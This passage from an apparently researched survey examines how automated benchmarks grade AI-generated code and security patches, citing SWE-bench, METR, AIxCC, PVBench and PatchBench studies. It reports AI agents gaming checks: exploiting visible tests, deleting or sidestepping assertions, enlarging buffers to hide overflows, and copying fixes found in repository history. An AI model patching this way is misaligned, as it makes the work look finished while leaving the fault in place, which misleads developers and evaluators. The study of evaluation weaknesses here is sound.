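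*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that SWE-ABS's developers inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests, and the 19.8% comes from the revised suite, though some tests of this kind may remain. Tests that demand unstated details also contributed to OpenAI's decisions to stop recommending SWE-bench Verified and then its successor, SWE-Bench Pro (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026).

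*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) directly measured how often automated re-grading goes wrong. Models from two families looked for wrong patches among those that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Two of the researchers then judged 15 of the patches labelled wrong, without knowing the labels. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12. The sample is small and SWE-ABS used a different method, but the result is a reason to treat 19.8% as closer to an upper estimate of the tests' false passes than to an exact count.

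### Do language models overfit less than the older tools?

Wang and colleagues make a good case that conclusions about older repair tools may not apply to SWE-bench, because its agents cannot see the grading tests. (Some agents that can see the tests exploit them.) Among the older tools, 95% of GenProg's passing patches were wrong, which fits this view.

The errors are also of a different kind. Nearly all of GenProg's passing patches just deleted something. Of the 77 differing patches that Wang and colleagues inspected, 21 behaved differently because they contained an extra change, and only four because they lacked a change the developers had made. Some of the extra changes were safety checks, which might be improvements, but extra changes also accounted for eight of the 22 patches that were definitely wrong.

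*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports the lowest rate of wrong passes. It uses programs from programming contests, whose organisers write tests to catch wrong solutions. Of the 216 passing patches that differed from the reference, only four (1.85%) were wrong. Its explanation is that the model starts from a nearly correct program and usually changes little, so the tests need to catch only small departures from the reference. The wrong patches did tend to rewrite more than necessary, but four patches are too few to establish a pattern. Few repositories have tests as demanding as a contest's, so this result is better evidence of what strong tests can achieve than of how often patches that pass SWE-bench are wrong.

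The re-gradings support the claim of less overfitting only indirectly. None of them ran an older tool and a language model on the same defects with the same tests, so some of the gap between 95% and 11–20% may come from differences between the benchmarks. They also count every wrong patch, whatever the cause. In the SymPy case, nothing had steered the agent towards the grading tests. It misdiagnosed the bug, and its patch passed because none of those tests used an imaginary point.

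The re-gradings also do not show the problem shrinking as agents improve. The top agent in SWE-ABS lost 83 of its 394 passes, or 21%, slightly more than the average for all 30 agents. Of the three agents that Wang and colleagues studied, the one with the highest score also had the largest share of passes that failed the full test suite, though the shares ranged only from 7.2% to 8.4%. This may be because better agents pass harder tasks, where a subtle mistake is more likely.

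### Patches that fix the bug but that maintainers would refuse

A patch can fix the reported bug and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. It might change an interface that other programs rely on, or be too messy to maintain. Counting such patches as wrong would confuse correctness with acceptability, but a team that wants to use an agent's work has to care about both.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for requirements that maintainers had raised when reviewing contributors' patches. It leaves out requests about formatting, naming and documentation, and keeps those that a test can check. The researchers used a language model to plant bugs in 75 Python repositories, producing 303 tasks that each have a bug to fix and a requirement to respect.

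In one task, a data library silently accepts a type of number that it can't write to a file. The functional test checks that the repaired library raises an error instead. A separate test checks the requirement that the error message name the unsupported type. The agent can read the issue and the requirement but can't see either test.

Four models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, and 221 of them (34%) broke the requirement. The share was 29.5% for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, and 53.6% for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest. When He and colleagues withheld the requirement, the share across all four models rose to about 49%. Withholding it is closer to the usual situation on SWE-bench, where the agent sees the issue but not what a reviewer would later ask for. However, stating the requirement lowered the share of tasks on which three of the four models fixed the bug by 3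 to 10 percentage points, although each model had only one attempt per task in each condition.

The 221 patches have different kinds of faults. Leaving a type's name out of an error message is minor, and the bug is still fixed. Other requirements called for the fix to cover related cases beyond the reported one, and the three stronger models failed these in 37% to 54% of their functional passes. A patch that fails this way arguably leaves part of the defect in place.

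He et al. kept a task only if they had a natural-looking patch that fixed the bug but broke the requirement. Every task therefore contained an opportunity to fail, so the 34% is also not a rate for ordinary repair work.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the grading tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason.

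Maintainers disagree with one another and change their standards over time, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted for 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. Before the adjustment, the models scored on average 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. After it, they scored 24 points lower, and about half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

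The maintainers rejected some patches in that half because they didn't fix the issue, some because they broke other code and some because of poor code quality, such as wordiness or disregard for the project's conventions. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often passing patches behave wrongly. The mix of reasons varied between models. Many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

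Pickiness about final details doesn't seem to explain the gap. METR also had each patch rated on how close it was to being mergeable, and counted any patch rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their patches. But it also favored the models, because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

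## What do security repair benchmarks actually check?

A security fix has to hold against every input an attacker might choose. Benchmarks usually check only that one harmful input no longer works. Some also try other attacks or check that the program still works as intended, but many can detect only flaws that crash the program.

Fixes for ordinary bugs are easier to grade because a test can check for the result the issue asks for, whereas a vulnerability report describes something that must never happen. Even experienced maintainers sometimes stop one attack and miss a related one. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) gives three examples from popular Python projects. A 2020 fix to PyYAML, which reads configuration files, still let attackers run their own code. Pillow, an image library, had an overflow in its TIFF decoder because an earlier fix was incomplete. Django had to return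 to a flaw that let attackers stall a site with text that was very slow to process. All three are in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, the public catalogue from which many security benchmarks take their tasks.

### Repeating the attack

The simplest check reruns the original proof-of-concept input under a sanitizer. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) passes any patch that compiles and stops the sanitizer from reporting the vulnerability on that input. The researchers checked that none of their own reference patches simply removed the vulnerable code, but an agent's patch that did so would pass.

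The result also depends on which sanitizer the harness uses and how many times it runs the PoC. Two vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) show why. In this competition, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found and patched vulnerabilities without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a flaw in the video decoder dav1d that let a number grow too large for its type. AddressSanitizer, the usual tool for catching bad memory accesses, doesn't detect this, but another sanitizer does. A flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only the second time the PoC ran. A harness that used the wrong sanitizer or ran the PoC only once could pass the unpatched program.

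A patch can also hide the symptom. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, warns against wrapping a Java program's entry points in code that catches every exception. The attack may still work, but the error that would have revealed it never reaches the harness.

Trying more attacks makes the check stronger. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a patch had to stop every known PoC for a vulnerability, including those rival systems had found. In the guide's worked example, one vulnerability has five PoCs, from three systems and the organisers, and a patch that stops only four doesn't count as a fix. Another vulnerability in the example has only one PoC, so pooling attacks doesn't strengthen its check. Meta's AutoPatchBench instead fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes, using the same fuzzing entry program that found the original crash.

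Some attacks work without crashing the program. VulnRepairEval runs a complete exploit, such as one that reads a secret file, against isolated copies of the original and patched programs. The exploit must succeed on the original and fail on the patched copy. This is closer to what an attacker does, but it still tests only one way to attack the program. The benchmark also doesn't use functional tests to decide whether a patch passes, so a patch could break the feature and still count as a repair.

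### Checking that the program still works

As the record program showed, regression tests catch a deleted feature only if they use it and check its output. Zhang and colleagues later ran two general-purpose repair agents on the AIxCC tasks. One patch to libavif, an image library, stopped the crash and passed every functional test but gave edge pixels the wrong colours.

The harness also has to protect these tests from the agent. Le and colleagues surveyed benchmarks and found four that run the project's existing tests in the agent's modified copy of the code, where the agent may have changed or deleted those tests. DARPA's rules gave no points to a patch that passed by editing the tests.

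AutoPatchBench looks for changes in behaviour that nobody wrote a test for, by comparing the patched program with the developers' fixed version while both run. The two fixes may be in different places. In the image viewer from earlier, the developers might check the number of colours when the viewer reads it, while the agent adds a check where the viewer copies the colours. Meta's tool handles this as follows:

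1. It records the chains of function calls that lead to each patched function and finds the closest function that the chains share, perhaps the one that loads an image.
2. It uses a debugger to pause both programs just above that function, after the patched code has returned.
3. It compares the arguments, local variables and return values, and repeats this on many inputs from fuzzing.

Some values, such as random identifiers, differ between runs for harmless reasons, so the tool runs each input three times and ignores values that change. It also ignores any field whose name contains "build" or "time", so it would miss an error in a field called "timeout". If both programs run out of time, it treats them as equivalent. On some tasks, the PoC never reached the comparison point in the developers' version, which left nothing to compare.

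### Judging a patch without running it

*Static analysis* examines code without running it and reports suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the source. It needs no attack input and covers code that no test reaches. But a general-purpose analyser has no information about what a particular project is supposed to do, so it can raise false alarms and miss flaws that depend on the project's own rules.

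Benchmarks rarely grade with static analysis. *CVE-Bench* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) gives the agent four static analysers as tools but grades the patch with tests. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) describes a planned bonus for patches that passed a linter, a tool that looks for common coding mistakes, but the final's scoring formula has no such bonus.

Another approach compares the text of the patch with the developers' fix. *Exact match* requires them to be identical. *BLEU*, a score from machine translation, measures how many short sequences of words they share, and *CodeBLEU* also compares the structure of the code and how data moves through it. These methods take little computation and don't need a working copy of the program.

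Comparing a patch's text with the reference fix is a poor guide to whether the patch works. In the record program from earlier, a check for `len > 512` differs from the correct `len > 256` by one number and leaves the overflow in place. In *Rethinking the Capability of Fine-Tuned Language Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Han, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found that BLEU and CodeBLEU correlated only weakly with security and correct behaviour. They also tested patches from three models, which repaired 4, 15 and 5 of 70 vulnerabilities. Only one of those 24 successful patches exactly matched the reference fix, so grading by exact match would have rejected the other 23.

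The developers' fix is also an imperfect standard. Developers often combine a security fix with unrelated changes, so Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, manually cut 1,000 fixes down to the lines that removed each vulnerability. A second group of experts revised 103 of them. If the developers' fix was incomplete, as in PyYAML's case, a close copy would score well but leave the program open to attack.

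Wei and colleagues also asked language models to compare the patches. The models often overlooked basic errors in the code and were misled by superficial similarity, so the main results rely on tests. Human reviewers can consider what a change is for, but Wei and colleagues point out that human judgements are subjective and often inconsistent.

### Which checks each benchmark uses

The types of flaw below mostly come from CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a standard list of software weaknesses.

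| Benchmark | Vulnerabilities | Languages | Types of flaw | What a patch must do to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | 200 | C, C++ | Memory errors | Build and stop the original PoC |
| AutoPatchBench | 136 | C, C++ | 11 types of crash | Build, stop the PoC, survive ten minutes of fuzzing and match the reference program's state |
| PatchEval | 1,000, of which 230 have runnable tests | Go, JavaScript, Python | 65, of which 39 are in the runnable set | Pass a PoC test and unit tests |
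| VulnRepairEval | 23 | Python | 9 | Make the original exploit fail |
| CVE-Bench | 509 | Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP | More than 16 | Pass a unit test that follows the exploit |
| Vul4J | 79 | Java | 25 | Pass PoC tests and functional tests |
| AIxCC final | 63 | C, Java | 34 | Build, pass functional tests and stop every known PoC, subject to human review |

(Another benchmark called CVE-Bench tests attacks on web applications and has no connection with this one.)

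Lee and colleagues cite AIxCC as a precedent for treating sanitizer reports as the ground truth, but SEC-bench omits the competition's functional tests and the rival systems' PoCs. The AIxCC organisers also reviewed the patches by hand after the final, and *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that competitors therefore had to produce correct patches, not merely plausible ones. DARPA credits the systems with finding 54 planted vulnerabilities and patching 43 of them.

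A wrong patch earned no points in the final and could lower the score for the whole task. DARPA multiplied that score by 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. A system with half its submissions accurate lost only about 6% of its score. Patches that failed the functional tests didn't count towards *r*, because developers normally revise a patch after a failed test.

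The choice of check also limits which vulnerabilities a benchmark can include. Lee and colleagues began with 38,201 database entries, had 898 candidates left once they required a sanitizer report and a usable environment, and verified 200 of those. PatchEval has runnable tests for only 230 of its 1,000 vulnerabilities, partly because the researchers allowed two hours to reproduce each one. VulnRepairEval started with about 450 vulnerabilities and ended with 23. The pass rates therefore cover only vulnerabilities that someone could reproduce, which may not be typical.

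### Thirteen benchmarks and datasets

Le and colleagues' survey covers 13 benchmarks and datasets that researchers use to evaluate vulnerability repair by language models. They differ widely in what decides a pass:

| What decides a pass | Benchmarks and datasets |
|---|---|
| A single PoC | SEC-bench, ARVO, ExtractFix |
| A PoC and existing regression tests | PatchAgent, Vul4C |
| PoC tests from the developers' fix | Vul4J |
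| Existing tests, with no PoC | VJBench |
| General test suites | SWE-bench, MultiSWE-bench, Agentless |
| No execution | Big-Vul, CVEfixes, VADER |

VJBench has the opposite weakness to benchmarks that run only a PoC. A patch that leaves the vulnerability untouched can pass if the project's existing tests don't exercise it.

Big-Vul and CVEfixes contain thousands of vulnerabilities with the developers' fixes, but no environment for running the programs. Researchers who use them often grade patches by text similarity instead. The developers of two of the models that Han and colleagues tested had done this. In VADER, experts score each patch from 0 to 10.

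Six of the 13 benchmarks also leave the project's full history in the repository, and an agent in one of Le and colleagues' runs found the fix there. SEC-bench is one of the six, although Lee and colleagues had removed suggested patches from the bug reports to prevent copying.

Every security benchmark in the survey that can run code covers either C and C++ or Java. The survey doesn't include PatchEval, CVE-Bench or VulnRepairEval, which run tests in other languages. Common flaws differ between languages. Wei and colleagues note that C and C++ benchmarks mostly contain memory errors, while programs in Python, JavaScript and Go often have authentication flaws or let attackers insert scripts into web pages. By their figures, C and C++ account for only about a quarter of reported CVEs.

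### Flaws that crash nothing

CVE-Bench includes a flaw in ajenti, a control panel for servers. To check a password, ajenti built a command for the operating system and pasted in the username exactly as the visitor had typed it:

```python
'/bin/su -c "/bin/echo SUCCESS" - %s' % username
```

A "username" containing a semicolon and a second command would make the server run that command too, which is called *command injection*. The program doesn't misuse memory and may keep running normally afterwards, so rerunning the attack and checking for a crash would not show whether a patch worked.

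A crash-based check can cover some of these flaws if someone writes a detector for them. In the AIxCC final, DARPA defined a vulnerability as a crash that an input could trigger through a fuzzing entry program. Yet the tasks included command injection and *path traversal*, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. For Java, the competition used Jazzer, a fuzzer with detectors that raise an error when the program performs certain dangerous actions. lkmidas (2025), who competed, reports that running out of time or memory also counted as a crash.

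| Type of flaw | Does a crash-based check detect it? |
|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Yes, with a memory sanitizer and an input that triggers it |
| Signed integer overflow | Only with a sanitizer for undefined behaviour |
| Endless loop | Only with a time limit |
| Command injection or path traversal | Only with a detector for that action |
| Script inserted into a web page | Usually not, because the server sends the page normally |
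| Missing permission check | Usually not, because the program returns a valid result |

Missing permission checks are especially hard to detect automatically. Suppose a customer of an online shop changes the order number in a web address and sees someone else's invoice. The program has found the requested invoice and displayed it correctly, so nothing in its memory or output looks wrong unless the oracle specifies who is allowed to see that invoice. A detector can't flag every invoice that belongs to another person, because an employee might have permission to open it.

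A test can check the rule directly by logging in as one customer, requesting another's invoice and confirming that the request is refused. PatchEval and CVE-Bench can use tests like this because neither benchmark depends on a crash. But such a test can miss a second route to the invoice, just as a test of only one caller can in the record program. If the shop also offers invoices as PDF downloads, an agent could add the permission check to the web page, pass the test and leave the downloads open to everyone.

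## How many patches that stop the exploit fail the developers' own tests?

Few security benchmarks run the tests that developers add with their fixes. When researchers ran these tests in two 2026 studies, roughly a third to a half of the patches that had stopped the crash did not pass.

### A crash in PHP's range() function

PHP's `range()` function lists the values from one endpoint to another, so `range('a', 'd')` gives four letters. If one endpoint is a number and the other is text, the function converts the text to a number. According to the PHP manual, a decimal endpoint produces a list of decimals. So `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 in steps of one, but it crashed PHP. PHP.Watch, a site that tracks changes to the language, lists this bug among the fixes in version 8.3.3.

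The function gives each endpoint a type code, which is 5 for a decimal number and 6 for ordinary text. The text `'0'` gets 7. That is normally PHP's code for an array, but here it seems to mark a single digit in quotes, which could be either text or a number. In simplified form, the function then does this:

```c
if (start >= 6 || end >= 6) {   /* at least one endpoint may be text */
    if (start + end < 12)       /* meant to catch a number mixed with text */
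        goto numbers;
    /* otherwise, read both endpoints as text */
}
```

The sum works as a shortcut as long as text always has the code 6:

| Call | Type codes | Sum | What PHP does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range('a', 'd')` | 6 and 6 | 12 | Reads both as text, correctly |
| `range(9.9, 'a')` | 5 and 6 | 11 | Treats both as numbers, correctly |
| `range(9.9, '0')` | 5 and 7 | 12 | Reads 9.9 as text and crashes |

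PHP's developers replaced the sum with two separate comparisons. If either code is below 6, the function now treats both endpoints as numbers, so `range(9.9, '0')` returns ten decimal numbers from 9.9 down to about 0.9.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares this fix with one from an AI repair system. The system left the faulty sum unchanged and added a check just before PHP reads the endpoints as text. If either endpoint isn't text, the function stops with an error. This prevents the crash but also rejects a call that the manual allows.

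Both patches stop the PoC and pass PHP's roughly 18,700 existing tests. No regression test could have told them apart, because a regression test has to pass before the fix, and the only mixed calls that reach the system's new check are those that used to crash.

The developers' test does separate the patches. It calls `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the result with the ten expected numbers. With the system's patch, PHP prints an error about the first argument instead, and the test fails. The test uses the same input as the PoC, so only the oracle has changed. (Le and colleagues give the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`, with an empty array. That looks like a slip, since the release notes name `range(9.9, '0')` and PHP has rejected arrays here since version 8.3.0.)

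### The failure rate in PVBench

To find out how common such patches are, Yu and colleagues built PVBench, a benchmark of 209 vulnerabilities in 20 C and C++ projects. Of these, 126 come from four large projects: PHP, Python's main interpreter, the compiler toolkit LLVM and the JavaScript engine V8. Each vulnerability comes with a PoC, a set of older tests and at least one developers' test.

The researchers tested PatchAgent and San2Patch, which specialise in vulnerabilities, and SWE-agent, a general-purpose agent. Each system made five attempts at every vulnerability with each of two models from spring 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, for 6,270 attempts in all. A patch passed the "basic tests" if it stopped the PoC and passed the older tests. The researchers ran the developers' test only on patches that passed the basic tests.

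Of the 2,952 patches that passed the basic tests, 1,250 failed the developers' tests, a false discovery rate of 42.3%.

| System | Model | Passed basic tests | Then failed developers' tests | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 | 41.7% |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 | 49.8% |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 | 48.2% |
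| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 | 42.0% |

The choice of test also changes how the systems compare. With Claude Sonnet 4, San2Patch passed the basic tests on 41% of its attempts and SWE-agent on 29%. Adding the developers' tests lowered those rates to 21% and 20%, so nearly all of San2Patch's lead came from patches that failed the developers' tests.

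The 42.3% is far above the 11–20% that re-gradings of SWE-bench suggest, but this doesn't show that agents are worse at security. SWE-bench already grades with developers' tests, so a patch like the one for `range()` would have failed there. PVBench measures how many such patches a benchmark accepts when it leaves those tests out.

The 1,250 failures are also not 1,250 separate pieces of evidence, because one vulnerability can contribute up to 30 patches. Sorted by vulnerability, the results look like this:

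| Patches that passed the basic tests | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Some, and all of them passed the developers' tests | 65 |
| Some, with mixed results on the developers' tests | 71 |
| Some, and all of them failed the developers' tests | 59 |

For the 59 vulnerabilities in the last row, a team couldn't have found an acceptable patch by running all three systems again and choosing from the patches that passed the basic tests. Yu and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the vulnerability and much less on the system or model.

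The false discovery rate also varied by type of flaw. It was high for null pointer errors, where a program tries to use an address that points to nothing, and for overflows of the stack, the memory that holds a function's local variables. Yu and colleagues suggest that both flaws have a well-known quick fix. A model can add a check for null or for length at the point of the crash without finding out why the value was bad.

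### What the developers' tests check

Nearly all developers' tests in PVBench start from the PoC and also specify the correct result. Yu and colleagues sort them into three kinds, mostly by the type of program each project produces.

**Output checking** suits programs that read a file and print something. The test runs the program on the PoC and compares its output with a saved copy of the expected output. The `range()` test works this way, as does a test for libxml2, a library that reads XML files. The libxml2 PoC is a file that defines an element as a substitute for itself, and the patched library must report a circular definition. Eleven projects, with 110 of the vulnerabilities, use this kind of test.

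**Intermediate checking** suits libraries, where the PoC is a small program that calls the library's functions. In HDF5, which stores scientific data, the PoC makes five calls and the fourth crashes. The developers' version checks the result after each call, and the fourth must return the library's failure code. Four projects, with 27 vulnerabilities, use this kind of check.

**Self-checking** tests suit interpreters, which run other people's code. The developers write the test as a script in the interpreter's own language, and the script checks its own results. In Python, a call to `sys.remote_exec` with `None` as its second argument crashed the interpreter. The test makes that call and requires a `TypeError`, Python's error for a value of the wrong type. It then repeats the call with 123, a value the PoC doesn't use. Five projects, with 72 vulnerabilities between them, use self-checking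 tests.

Most of the added strength therefore comes from the oracle. Without extra inputs like the 123, a developers' test won't reveal a vulnerability that remains on another path through the program.

### Why patches failed

Yu and colleagues compared all 1,250 failed patches with the developers' fixes and assigned each a cause.

The largest group, 680 patches, changed the right function but broke a specification, such as a language standard or a documented feature. The patch for `range()` is one of them. The repair systems worked mainly from the code and a description of the vulnerability, and nothing in the faulty code indicated that mixing 9.9 with `'0'` was legal. The researchers suggest also giving repair systems the project's documentation.

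The study counted another 515 patches as missing the root cause because they changed a different function than the developers did. For example, Python's `ast` module represents a program as a tree of objects, and every class of object in the tree should have a list of its fields. If a script deleted that list and then created an object, Python crashed in a general routine that checks whether a sequence contains an item. A repair system added a null check to that routine. The developers instead changed the code that creates the object. That code had treated the list as optional, and it now reports a missing list immediately.

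The remaining 55 patches took the right approach in the right place but were poorly coded. In LLVM, for example, a calculation could exceed the largest number that fits in 64 bits. One patch added two numbers and checked that the total was larger than the first, which works only if an overflow makes the total smaller. In C++, however, the result of such an overflow is undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens and delete the check. The developers instead used a function that does the addition and reports any overflow.

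### What the reviewers found among the passes

Yu and colleagues also read the 1,702 patches that passed everything:

| Judgement | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' patch | 1,266 | 74.4% |
| Correct but slower or more wasteful of memory | 56 | 3.3% |
| Correct but less clear | 208 | 12.2% |
| Evades a check instead of repairing the fault | 172 | 10.1% |

To count as equivalent to the developers' fix, a patch had to change the same function, follow the same logic without side effects, and need no more time or memory. The second row includes a Python fix that sets every entry in a list to a safe starting value. The developers instead recorded how many entries the program had filled, which takes one step however long the list is. Yu and colleagues don't treat this as an error, since the difference may not matter to the project.

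The 172 patches in the last row are wrong even though they passed the developers' tests. Some dealt with a buffer overflow by making the buffer much larger than necessary, which leaves the faulty calculation in place and moves the overflow further away. Others dealt with a failed *assertion* (a line that stops the program if a condition the developers rely on is false) by deleting it, or by changing a variable just before it so that the condition would hold.

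Adding these 172 to the 1,250 gives 1,422 wrong patches among the 2,952 that passed the basic tests, or 48%. This assumes that every patch that failed any of the developers' tests was wrong.

### Do newer models do better?

Le and colleagues used developers' tests to compare three Claude models on 112 bugs in 84 projects. Of these bugs, 62 are in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. The models all used the same agent software, OpenCode, and had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each bug. They were not given the PoC, but they were given instructions for building and testing each project, which can raise PoC scores.

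| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the old regression tests | Passed the developers' tests | Stopped the PoC but failed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

By the PoC alone, Opus 4.7 has nearly solved the benchmark. Yet a third of the patches behind that score fail the developers' tests.

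Le and colleagues' claim that models improve much faster at stopping the PoC than at passing developers' tests holds for the relative drop in failures, but not for the gain in percentage points. From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the number of bugs on which the model failed to stop the PoC fell by more than half, from 25 to 11, while failures on the developers' tests fell by 30%, from 63 to 44. The score on the developers' tests rose by 17 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for stopping the PoC. Nearly three-quarters of the 17-point gain came with Opus 4.7. The two Sonnet models differ by only five bugs on the developers' tests, which could easily be chance with one attempt per bug.

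The share of false passes seems to fall as models improve, at least in the latest step. The bugs are all historical and their fixes are public, so some of the gain may come from fixes that Opus 4.7 saw in training. Le and colleagues point out that memory can't explain the failures, because a model that recalled the developers' fix exactly would pass the developers' test.

The old regression tests barely separated the models. Sonnet 4.0, the weakest model, scored highest, with patches that passed on 109 of the 112 bugs, compared with 106 for each of the other two. An agent that submitted no patch would normally score 100%, because the vulnerable program already passes its old tests. A patch fails only if it breaks something the tests check, and *DeepDiff* (2026) notes that the tests may not even reach the patched code.

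Le and colleagues' results broadly agree with PVBench. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model in both studies, has a false discovery rate of 44% in Le and colleagues' study and 41% across the three systems in PVBench. This agreement is weaker evidence because the studies share two researchers and PVBench includes all ten of Le and colleagues' C and C++ projects. But most of the 112 bugs in Le and colleagues' study are in Go and Rust, and patches in those languages also failed the developers' tests. Among Sonnet 4 patches that stopped the PoC, 14 of 23 failed these tests in C and C++, 17 of 43 in Go and 7 of 21 in Rust.

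### Do the tests demand one design among several?

Developers who fix a crash can often choose whether the program reports an error, skips the bad data or substitutes a default value, and the test they write will match their choice. An agent that made another reasonable choice would fail that test without having made a mistake. Audits of other benchmarks have found tests that are too strict in this way.

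The objection has some merit because of how developers produce these tests. To check output, they typically run the fixed program on the PoC and save whatever it prints as the expected output. Five of the projects in PVBench have scripts that do this. One test for Exiv2, which reads the data attached to photos, requires a particular exit code and exact wording in the messages, so a patch that rejected the same bad file with a different message would fail. By contrast, the `range()` test requires only the behavior that the manual describes.

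For 59 vulnerabilities, every patch that stopped the exploit failed the developers' tests. This could happen because a test required something no agent could have worked out, or because the obvious fix was wrong, as it was for `range()`.

Both research teams ruled out some unfair tests through their choice of cases. Yu and colleagues kept only fixes that left the program's features unchanged, so a test couldn't require a feature that the agent had no reason to add. Le and colleagues excluded fixes that came without a meaningful test. They used the developers' tests with only small technical changes, and confirmed that the developers' patch passed. But none of these steps removes a test that requires one error message when another would do.

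The harness can also cause a failure. In Fiber, a Go web framework, an agent fixed the vulnerability correctly and improved an existing test to cover it. The developers had changed the same test, so the harness couldn't apply their version over the agent's and recorded a failure. In one full run, such collisions affected about 32% of cases. Le and colleagues' harness now restores the test files before it adds the developers' tests.

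The manual reviews offer some evidence that the tests aren't too rigid. Of the 1,702 patches that passed in PVBench, the reviewers judged 264 correct but slower or less clear than the developers' versions, so the tests accepted some other ways of fixing the bug. But for the 1,250 that failed, the reviewers could choose from only three causes, all of them faults in the patch. They had no category for a good patch that failed an overly strict test, so the review couldn't show how many such patches there were. The root-cause group is the most doubtful, because a fix in a different function isn't necessarily wrong. Le and colleagues report no systematic review of the patches and acknowledge that some developers' tests may be too narrow.

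Le and colleagues recommend treating the pass rate on developers' tests as a lower bound on the quality of the patches, while Yu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the success rate. Strictly, it is neither, because the 172 patches that evaded a check make the rate too high and any good patch that failed a strict test makes it too low.

A more cautious estimate for PVBench counts only the 680 patches that broke a specification and the 172 that evaded a check. Those 852 wrong patches are 29% of the 2,952, compared with 48% if every failed patch is counted as wrong. Even the lower figure depends on the reviewers' judgement of what each specification required. METR had maintainers review human-written patches to see how strict the maintainers were, but neither of these studies measured how many independent human fixes would fail the developers' tests.

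## What happens when passing security patches meet many more inputs?

The developers' tests in PVBench mostly reuse the PoC's input and check the result more strictly. Another way to strengthen a grade is to run the patched program on new inputs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *PATCHBENCH* with patches from 11 agents. On average, the agents stopped the original PoC on 83.1% of tasks, but they solved only 45.3% when their patches also had to handle new inputs and pass the project's tests.

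### A crash in mruby's virtual machine, caused by its compiler

PatchBench focuses on vulnerabilities where the crash is far from the mistake. Shen and colleagues illustrate the problem with CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. In mruby, a compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine then carries them out.

The compiler and the virtual machine have to follow the same rule for passing arguments to a method. If there are 14 or fewer arguments, each gets its own storage slot. If there are 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array that takes a single slot. The virtual machine counts the arguments to determine whether to expect an array.

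The bug affects assignments to part of an object, such as replacing a few characters in a string. The new value counts as one argument, and any keyword arguments (those passed by name) together count as one more. The compiler should therefore start packing at 14 positional arguments if there are no keywords, and at 13 if there are. One condition in the compiler used 14 in both cases:

| Positional arguments | Keywords | New value | Total | Does the compiler pack them? | Does the virtual machine expect an array? |
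|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 1 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 | No | No |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 15 | No | Yes |

In the last case, the virtual machine treats the first argument as the address of an array and reads memory that it shouldn't. The sanitizer's report names only functions in the virtual machine, and so does OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. The entry describes a bad read in `mrb_get_args`, the function that collects the arguments. But mruby's developers fixed the condition in the compiler.

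An agent that worked on this bug left the compiler alone. It added a check at the crash site, in the virtual machine's code for string assignment, that the first argument really is an array. This stopped the PoC but left two problems:

- Other routines that read arguments have no such check, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes a bad read.
- If the first argument happens to be a genuine array, it passes the check. The virtual machine then unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list, and the program carries on with the wrong arguments. Nothing crashes, so a sanitizer has nothing to report.

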